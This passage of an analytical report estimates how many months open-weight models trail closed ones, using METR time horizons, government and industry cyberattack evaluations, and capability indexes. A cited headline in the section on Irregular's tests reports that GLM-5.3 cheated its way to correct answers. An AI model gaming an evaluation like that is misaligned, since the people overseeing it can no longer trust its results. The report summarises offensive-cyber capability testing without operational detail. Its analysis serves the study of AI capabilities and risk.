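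### DeepSeek's models on AI research tasks

METR scored R1 separately on RE-Bench, where an agent tries to get the best result it can on a machine-learning problem within a time budget. METR used six of the seven problems, leaving out one about predicting how performance changes with scale because models often did well on it through lucky guesses.

R1 worked in 30-minute runs using a scaffold called AIDE, and V3 gave feedback on its attempts. To simulate a longer time budget, METR took the best score from several runs, so one hour meant the better of two runs and 16 hours meant the best of 32. The human scores came from 61 professionals who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR simulated 16 hours of human work by taking the better of two people's attempts.

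With 16 hours per problem, R1 performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile. It needed all 16 hours to score about as well as o1 did in one.

METR's report ranks R1 inconsistently against closed models. In the summary, METR places R1 marginally above V3 and level with GPT-4o, but in the detailed results it places R1 below GPT-4o, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Both rankings give a much longer lag than the general tasks do. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 252 days before R1. Anthropic released the first Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, 322 days before R1. If R1 was below Claude 3, its lag was at least 322 days, because an older closed model might also have beaten it.

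So R1 was three months behind on general tasks and between eight and eleven months behind on AI research tasks. V3's lags on the two sets of tasks were much closer. If V3 was also roughly level with GPT-4o on the research tasks, it was 227 days behind on them, compared with 189 days on the general ones. R1's lag on general tasks was short because a small gain in time horizon over V3 put it just past o1-preview. It made no comparable gain on the research tasks, so its lag there grew by the 25 days between the two DeepSeek releases.

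The general result is more reliable than the RE-Bench result because it uses 76 tasks and METR had a development set for improving the scaffold. RE-Bench had six problems and no development set, and the scaffolds and run lengths differed between models. But R1's deficit on research tasks is too large to ignore. The time horizon alone would understate the lag for someone worried about open-weight models speeding up AI development, because it averages research problems with many other kinds of work.

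### The mid-2025 DeepSeek and Qwen models

On 27 June 2025, METR published another evaluation of open-weight models, this time covering several from DeepSeek and Alibaba together. METR (2025), its progress report for that summer, lists them alongside Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4. In a summary reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR described the evaluation as preliminary and put the autonomous capabilities of DeepSeek's mid-2025 models at about the level of frontier models from late 2024.

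R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated R1, has a horizon between those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, and o1, released that December. Its matched-model lag is 174 days when counted from o1 and 218 days when counted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the closest model below it.

DeepSeek therefore fell further behind closed models during the first half of 2025. On TH1.0, its best time horizon rose from 26.9 to 32 minutes in the 128 days between R1 and R1-0528, a quarter of a doubling. At 165 days per doubling, the closed frontier would have gained about three quarters of a doubling in the same period. The difference equals 87 days of progress at the closed frontier's rate, almost exactly the amount by which the matched-model lag grew.

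The ratio of horizons also grew. When R1 came out, o1's horizon was about one and a half times as long. When R1-0528 followed, OpenAI had already released o3, whose horizon was roughly three times as long as R1-0528's. Errors in individual horizons could explain some of this change, but the choice of conversion rule can't easily explain why the lag and the ratio both doubled.

The table gives the matched-model lag for each open-weight model with a usable horizon. METR did not publish these lags; this report calculates them from release dates.

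| Model | Weights released | 50% horizon | Task set | First closed model at that level | Its release | Matched-model lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | about 5 min | TH1.0 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | about 30 min | METR's V3 evaluation, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20 June 2024 | 189 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 35 min | METR's R1 evaluation, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 22 October 2024 | 90 days |
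| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 32 min | TH1.0 | o1 | 5 December 2024 | 174 days |

Each row compares models on one task set, so the lags can be compared across rows, but the horizons can't. R1-0528 appears to have a shorter horizon than R1 only because their rows use different tasks. On TH1.0, where both have a value, R1-0528 has the longer horizon.

Most of the catching up that METR recorded took place in the four months between Qwen2.5-72B and R1, before R1-0528 began to slip back.

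### gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and METR added it to the chart the next day, in the same update as GPT-5. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and METR added it 13 days later, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both open-weight models belong to the TH1.0 series, which covers models up to November 2025.

A rough reading of the chart is enough to work out a matched-model lag, because the lag changes only at the levels where a closed model set a record. A TH1.0 horizon between 39 and 56 minutes would exceed o1's and match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. This would put gpt-oss-120b 162 days behind and Kimi K2 Thinking 255 days behind. A horizon between 56 and about 90 minutes would match o3, released on 16 April 2025, and reduce the lags to 111 and 204 days.

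To match R1's 90-day lag, Kimi K2 Thinking would have needed a longer horizon than every closed model released before GPT-5, which came out 91 days before it and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Moonshot AI could therefore have doubled R1-0528's 32-minute horizon, a large improvement in five months, and still have had a longer lag than DeepSeek had in May.

### Why the series stops

METR doesn't promise to test every notable model. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, though it also tests some models out of curiosity. Testing an open-weight model also requires extra work to find a suitable host.

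The move to TH1.1 in January 2026 reduced coverage further. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, and some early ones would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. Excluding those models makes sense for a chart of the fastest progress, but calculating a lag requires horizons for the models that are behind.

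As a result, the 2025 open-weight models and the 2026 closed models have no task set in common, so Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 4.6. The November 2026 measurements by Kinniment and colleagues use another task set, TH2. An open-weight model's horizon on TH2 could be used to calculate a valid lag only if METR had also run closed models on TH2, including some old enough to be at the open-weight model's level.

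METR's coverage was also selective in 2025. Its log contains DeepSeek, Qwen, gpt-oss and Kimi models but no GLM models, so its data may overstate the lag at some points.

The strongest closed models are hard to measure because TH1.1 becomes unreliable above 16 hours, but calculating a matched-model lag requires precise measurements only around the open-weight model's own level. For an open-weight model with a horizon of a few hours, METR already has TH1.1 values for the closed models that passed that level in 2025 and early 2026, so evaluating the open-weight model would be enough to extend the series.

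## What lag have others computed from long agent tasks?

METR's last published time horizon for an open-weight model dates from November 2025, so computing a lag for 2026 requires extending METR's old data or running new tests. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, extended the data and got a lag of 4.4 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to cyberattack tasks and got 5.7 months. Government institutes in Britain and the United States ran recent open-weight models on agent tasks without computing time horizons, and most of the lags they found are between four and eight months.

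Such agent scores are enough to compute a matched-model lag, but they don't give a task length, so they can't show how many doublings in task length separate an open-weight model from the closed frontier.

### Mozilla's 4.4 months

Mozilla published version 1.1 of its *State of Open Source AI* on 15 September 2026, with data up to 1 September. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons. In that fit, closed models handle tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models reach that level about 4.4 months later. The open-weight horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed one every 5.5 months.

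Tom's Hardware doesn't list the open-weight models in the fit, and Mozilla had few to choose from. The newest open-weight model with a METR horizon was Kimi K2 Thinking. Its horizon was 58 minutes on TH1.0, according to a reader's comment under *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark. That is just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and well below o3's, so Kimi K2 Thinking was 204 to 255 days behind (about seven to eight months).

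METR's old task set, TH1.0, is enough to reproduce Mozilla's numbers closely. A straight line through the TH1.0 horizons of four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1, R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking) has a doubling time of 4.2 months. The line through the thirteen closed models that set records on TH1.0 has a doubling time of 5.4 months (165 days). The right-hand column below shows the results of extending both lines to 1 September 2026.

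| | Mozilla's fit | TH1.0 lines, extended to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed doubling time | 5.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Open-weight doubling time | 3.9 months | 4.2 months |
| Closed horizon | 8 to 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Lag | 4.4 months | 4.1 months |

The match suggests that the 4.4-month lag is a projection from models released by November 2025, not a measurement of the open-weight models of 2026. It doesn't prove that Mozilla worked this way, and the four-model line omits some models, including gpt-oss-120b. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, the two lines were seven months apart. The lag shrinks to 4.4 months only if open-weight models kept up their faster growth for another ten months.

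That faster growth depends heavily on one old model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose horizon of only five minutes in September 2024 makes the open-weight line steep. Without it, the line through the other three models shows the horizon doubling every 8.5 months, and the projected lag in September 2026 is over a year.

Mozilla's two growth rates also imply that open-weight models will soon catch up:

gap today: 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.80 doublings

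gain per month: 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings

time to close the gap: 0.80 / 0.075 = about 10.7 months

If the 4.4-month lag applies to 1 September 2026, open-weight models would catch up in late July 2027. Run backwards, the same rates give a lag of about 12 months in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but METR's tests put R1 only three to four months behind. R1 was unusually good for its date, so this doesn't refute the fit, but it shows that individual models can lie far from the trend line.

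Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models looks too long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, and at that rate the gap would take about three and a half years to close. With the 3.6 months reported for METR's TH2 measurements, closed models' time horizons would grow faster than those of open-weight models, and the lag would increase.

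METR's results for individual closed models are also above Mozilla's line. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so a closed model had reached the top of Mozilla's range almost seven months before the data cut-off. The extended open-weight line reaches six hours in September 2026, but even if an open-weight model had a six-hour horizon by then, its matched-model lag would be nearly seven months or more.

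Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware cites a TIME article in which Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, described the report as partly advocacy. When Mozilla announced the first edition in July, it said open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and put the performance gap at 3%. But that edition found closed models still ahead on reasoning and complex agent work, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. The shortage of data is a bigger problem for the 4.4-month figure than the advocacy, since a neutral analyst who fitted the same few horizons would get a similar answer.

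The 4.4-month figure also describes models running on a hosting company's servers, and people who run models on their own hardware are further behind. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerator chips. On the composite index that Mozilla uses, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

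The LessWrong post sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passes each one. METR's time horizons are one of the post's eight benchmarks with private tasks. Across all eight, the best open-weight models in 2026 were 8 to 10 months behind. The gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew, which contradicts the steady narrowing in Mozilla's fit. However, the post pools all the results into a single trend, and the other seven benchmarks don't measure time horizons.

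### A time horizon for cyberattacks

Lyptus Research measured its own horizons instead of using METR's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 offensive-security tasks and ten professional security experts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months as well. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the study, identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5.

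The lag equals the doubling time, so the doublings rule puts GLM-5 one doubling behind. Its horizon would be about half the closed frontier's, or an hour and a half. Neither account gives GLM-5's horizon, so this estimate is based only on the two rates.

Of the lags published for 2026 models, this one follows METR's procedure most closely, but it covers only cyberattacks and is sensitive to the token budget. The three-hour horizons come from runs limited to two million tokens. When Lyptus used a ten-million-token limit to re-run the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's rate, which is much longer than the lag itself. Some of the rise may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. The summaries report the larger budget's effect only for GPT-5.3 Codex, so GLM-5's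 lag at ten million tokens could be longer or shorter.

### AISI's short tasks and 20-hour attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April 2026).

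AISI first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty.

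Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts GLM-5.2's lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. AISI matches DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Import AI uses the same chart but places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag between five and more than eight months.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. It describes one range in detail, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

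| Model | 70 narrow tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6, about 4 months older | level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the attack is probably more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best closed models for cyberattacks even when it was new.

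Published lags usually differ from one another in several ways at once, such as the evaluator, the open-weight model and the way of counting months. AISI tested the same two models in the same field and counted from release dates both times, so none of these differences can explain why both lags grew on the longer task. However, the token budgets and scoring changed along with the task length.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. One obstacle can also decide how far a model gets when each step depends on earlier ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it had got past that point, its lag on the range might also have been about four months. AISI can't tell from the record whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step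 or can't keep following a long plan.

Average steps completed is also not a time horizon. METR would count a model that gets through 11 of the 20-hour attack's 32 steps as failing the task. AISI could include the attack in a horizon estimate, but it would need many other tasks of different lengths to fit a curve.

AISI did little to adapt its setup to the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. When it tested narrow tasks with a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task and the full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

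AISI's internal tests had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested both generations of models itself, and the drop to four to seven months supports Mozilla's claim that the gap is narrowing, at least for cyberattacks. The 2025 lags are longer than the three months METR found for R1 on general tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the overall gap at four to eight months, based on external data.

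### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on cyber tests

The AISI comparison predates two stronger open-weight models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

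The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models score points for each stage they reach in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. At the most serious stage, a model runs its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes call the assessment preliminary and don't give a lag in months.

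Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and three groups have since published results relevant to its lag behind closed models. Anthropic ran ExploitBench and counted complete exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. Mythos Preview came out in April, so GLM-5.3 would be about four months behind on this test. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells closed models and published the comparison as part of a warning about GLM-5.3's open weights.

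A test by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, suggests a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multistage attacks on simulated networks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at GPT-5.2's level, it is about eight months behind. This estimate is loose because Irregular was describing a pattern of improvement and did not match the two models by score.

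Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its general index. Tom's Hardware treats that four-month figure as support for Mozilla's estimate, but the general index doesn't measure time horizons, and the lag Epoch AI reports for cyber capabilities is longer than Mozilla's estimate.

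### US government evaluations

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025, it found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading US ones. It has put DeepSeek V4 Pro (which AISI calls V4-Pro) about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

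CAISI controlled the scaffold and token budget for every model and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Like Epoch, it estimates one ability score for each model from that model's successes and failures on many tasks. A model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

CAISI's eight-month estimate only partly measures lag on agent tasks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Models work as agents, using tools over many steps, in the cyber and software engineering tests, while the tests in the other three fields consist of questions and puzzles.

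CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives a separate lag for cyber tasks. It rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its narrow tasks. The cyber lag comes from agent tasks and is the shorter of the two, so agent tasks don't always put open-weight models further behind.

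Scores on individual benchmarks vary more than you would expect from either lag. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive has 285 hard puzzles from a security training site.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (agent, private) | 42% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
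| CTF-Archive (agent, public) | 39% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (agent, public) | 75% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (questions, public) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but trails it by 18 percentage points on PortBench, where it is no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months earlier. Its PortBench lag is therefore at least four months and probably longer, but CAISI doesn't say which earlier closed model first scored 42%.

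CAISI did not time people on PortBench, so the score can't be converted into a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified is also an agent test, but the gap to Opus 4.6 there is only four points. Its tasks are mostly short repairs to existing code, whereas PortBench requires a working version of a whole program.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the smallest gap among the agent tests. It sets tasks for agents to carry out on a command line, and the testing company vals.ai runs every model through the same scaffold. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's chart of the results, reports that GLM-5.2 scored within one point of Claude Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 was at most about four months behind Opus 4.7 on this test. Developers can see and prepare for Terminal-Bench's tasks, but not PortBench's. CAISI quotes Zhipu AI's own claim that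 GLM-5.2's coding ability is between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which is close to the Terminal-Bench result. On PortBench, however, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

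## What lag do question-answering benchmarks give for the same models?

On question-answering benchmarks, and on composite indexes that mix them with agent tasks, the open-weight models METR tested in 2025 lag closed ones by about three to eight months. The range on METR's agent tasks is similar. For two models, R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, each model's lag is the same to the day on both kinds of measure.

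That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because closed developers set a new record on TH1.0 only every two or three months. Two tests can easily select the same closed model but give different estimates of the gap to the frontier.

### DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA Diamond

The two kinds of test seem to give different lags for DeepSeek-V3. On METR's agent tasks, it was level with Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. On GPQA questions, METR found it close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which came out four months later.

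GPQA's questions are public, so a model may have seen them, with their answers, during training. To check for memorisation, METR tested V3 on the original questions, on paraphrases of them, and on 18 unpublished questions. A model that had memorised the wording should score lower on the paraphrases, and one that had memorised the answers should score lower on the unpublished questions. V3 scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in this check, which is some evidence that V3 knew the science. But for a model that gets 58% right, the standard error on 18 questions is about 12 percentage points, so the check could have detected only a large drop on the unpublished questions.

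The four-month difference depends on what older closed models scored. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond:

| Closed model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 49% | 2.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20 June 2024 | 56% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | 24 September 2024 | 58% | 3.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 22 October 2024 | 58% | 2.3 points |

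The two Sonnets' scores differ by two points, or four questions out of 198. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 3.4 points, so the gap is too small to distinguish the two models. Counting V3 as level with the original Sonnet gives a lag of 189 days, the same as on METR's agent tasks.

Taking the scores at face value doesn't support a four-month difference between the lags either, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wasn't the first closed model to reach 58%. Google's updated Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that score 28 days earlier, which puts V3 at least 93 days behind instead of 65. OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September and score higher than that Gemini model on Epoch's composite index. If they also beat it on GPQA Diamond, V3's lag is 105 days. On METR's agent tasks, the lag is likewise either 189 or 105 days.

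A few questions can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI measured Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, at 51%. The first closed model to score higher was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days earlier. But GPT-4o at 49% and Claude 3 Opus at 48% are both within the measurement error of Llama's score, and counting from their releases gives lags of 71 and 141 days.

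### The other models METR tested

Comparable GPQA scores are scarce for the other open-weight models, so most of the lags below come from broader tests. Tests marked "Mixed" combine question sets with agent tasks. The Epoch lags use the strict matched-model rule and the index scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 (for V3 and R1-0528) and May 2026 (for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking).

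| Open-weight model | Lag on METR's tasks | Lag on the other test | Other test | Closed model matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 189 days | 93 to 189 days | GPQA Diamond (static) | see above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 189 days | 105 days | Epoch Capabilities Index (mixed) | o1-preview, o1-mini |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 days | 130 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (mixed) | released 12 September 2024 |
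| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 174 days | 174 days | Epoch Capabilities Index (mixed) | o1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 111 or 162 days | at least 111 days | GPQA Diamond (static) | o4-mini |
| gpt-oss-120b | 111 or 162 days | 186 or 243 days | Epoch Capabilities Index (mixed) | o3-mini or o1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 204 days | 204 days | Epoch Capabilities Index (mixed) | o3, o4-mini |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, which is how long before R1 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. This is the upper end of the 90 to 130 days that METR's results allow.

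The aggregator AI Stats lists GPQA scores of 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4% for o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. The comparison is rough because the scores differ by two or three questions and don't come from one evaluator. Another closed model may have passed 80.1% before o4-mini, so the 111-day lag between the two models is a minimum.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on its own set of tests and placed it above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). This again gives a lag of at least 111 days. The company's index was close to a pure question-answering test at the time. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists seven components, which cover science and general knowledge, competition mathematics and short programming problems, but no long agent tasks.

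Two other open-weight models beat gpt-oss-120b on that index: R1-0528 with 59 points and a Qwen3 model from July 2025 with 64. On the Epoch index, the Qwen3 model was 100 days behind o3 and o4-mini, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly lower three months later. METR has no usable horizon for the Qwen3 model, so METR's series may have missed the best open-weight model of that summer.

The Epoch lags are uncertain too. Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 145.6 has an interval from 142.4 to 152.1, which extends above GPT-5's 150. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have reached Kimi's level three weeks before o3 did. R1-0528's lag is 174 days if counted from o1's first release on 5 December 2024, but 162 days if counted from the version Epoch AI tested, dated 17 December.

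### The size of the gap on the same models

Equal lags can correspond to gaps of different sizes. Epoch AI noted that when it launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Dividing an index gap by five therefore gives a rough number of doublings to compare with METR's own measurements.

| Open-weight model | Best closed model at its release | Gap on the Epoch index | Index gap in doublings | METR's gap in doublings |
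|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | 8.2 points | 1.6 | about 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 | 4.5 points | 0.9 | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | 4.4 points | 0.9 | 1.2 |

V3 lagged further on the index than on METR's tasks, by about one doubling, or five months of frontier progress at TH1.0's rate. Its competitor, o1, reasons at length before answering, but V3 doesn't. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking do reason at length, and both lagged further on METR's tasks than on the index, R1-0528 by more than three months of progress and Kimi K2 Thinking by two.

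That would be consistent with open-weight developers having caught up faster on questions than on long tasks, but three models are too few to establish it. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, and the five-point rule is approximate.

### Averages across many models

Most published estimates describe the best open-weight models as a group. They also measure different things:

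| Test | Kind | Models or period covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | mixed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | mixed | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | mixed | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | mixed | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
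| Nine public benchmarks | mostly static | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | mostly static | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Questions about furniture assembly | static | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The mixed indexes don't isolate question answering. According to Epoch AI, its index now draws on 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and several mathematics sets, but also Terminal-Bench, computer-use tests, and METR's time horizons. Comparing the index with METR's results is therefore partly circular. A model needs scores on only four of the 59 benchmarks to get a rating, so two models' ratings can rest on quite different tests.

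None of the seven components of the Artificial Analysis index in early 2025 was a long agent task. In the current 2026 version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agent work such as office projects, changes to real software and scientific workflows carries about 60% of the weight. Lags on the 2025 and 2026 versions therefore measure different things, even though the index has kept its name.

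### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI estimated the 3.5-month lag by plotting the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaging the time between the two lines at each level of the index. The 90% interval is 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if its score isn't significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counts as matching GPT-4, with 126.

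This tolerance can remove a lag. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.05, and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, scored 130. Epoch AI treats the two as tied, so it counts Llama's lag as zero. Under the strict matched-model rule, the first closed model to match Llama is GPT-4o, which scored 128.42, and the lag is 71 days. Raschka also gets 71 days for Llama on another index.

For 2026, Epoch AI averaged the lag over days instead of index levels. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To meet that test, the open-weight model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of fits to resampled benchmark scores. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed frontier's raises the average to six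 months.

The increase from 3.5 to 4 months doesn't show that the gap widened, because the interval around the earlier estimate includes 4 months and a daily average also counts the lag that builds up between releases. The newsletter Interconnects cites another plot of the same index and puts the gap at roughly 3 to 7 months since R1.

The size of the 2026 gap suggests a lag nearer the stricter figure. Open-weight models trailed by eight index points on average, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released 8.5 months apart. Over the same period, the best closed score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a gain of eight points takes just over seven months. By the five-point rule, eight points equal 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, so the best open-weight model would have about a third of the closed frontier's time horizon. Mozilla's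 fit implies a gap of only 0.8 doublings in September 2026, but the five-point rule dates from 2025 and may no longer hold.

Individual releases also fit the longer figure. Under the strict rule, Epoch AI's scores put Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, 173 days behind GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6, released in April, 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5, released in February, was 301 days, or nearly ten months, behind o3 and o4-mini. Lyptus Research's time horizons for cyberattacks gave GLM-5 a lag of 5.7 months, so the mixed index gives the longer lag for that model.

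### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.2 is the 2026 model with results on the widest range of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal site, applied the matched-model rule to the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. An earlier closed model may have reached that score first, so the lag on GPQA Diamond is at least about four months.

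AISI's narrow cyber tasks also gave a lag of about four months. Its 20-hour simulated attack gave a lag of just under seven months, the only clearly longer one among these tests.

GPQA Diamond can no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller, cheaper model, 95.3%. The difference is two questions. An open-weight model that scored 95% would appear to match the best closed models, regardless of its ability on harder work.

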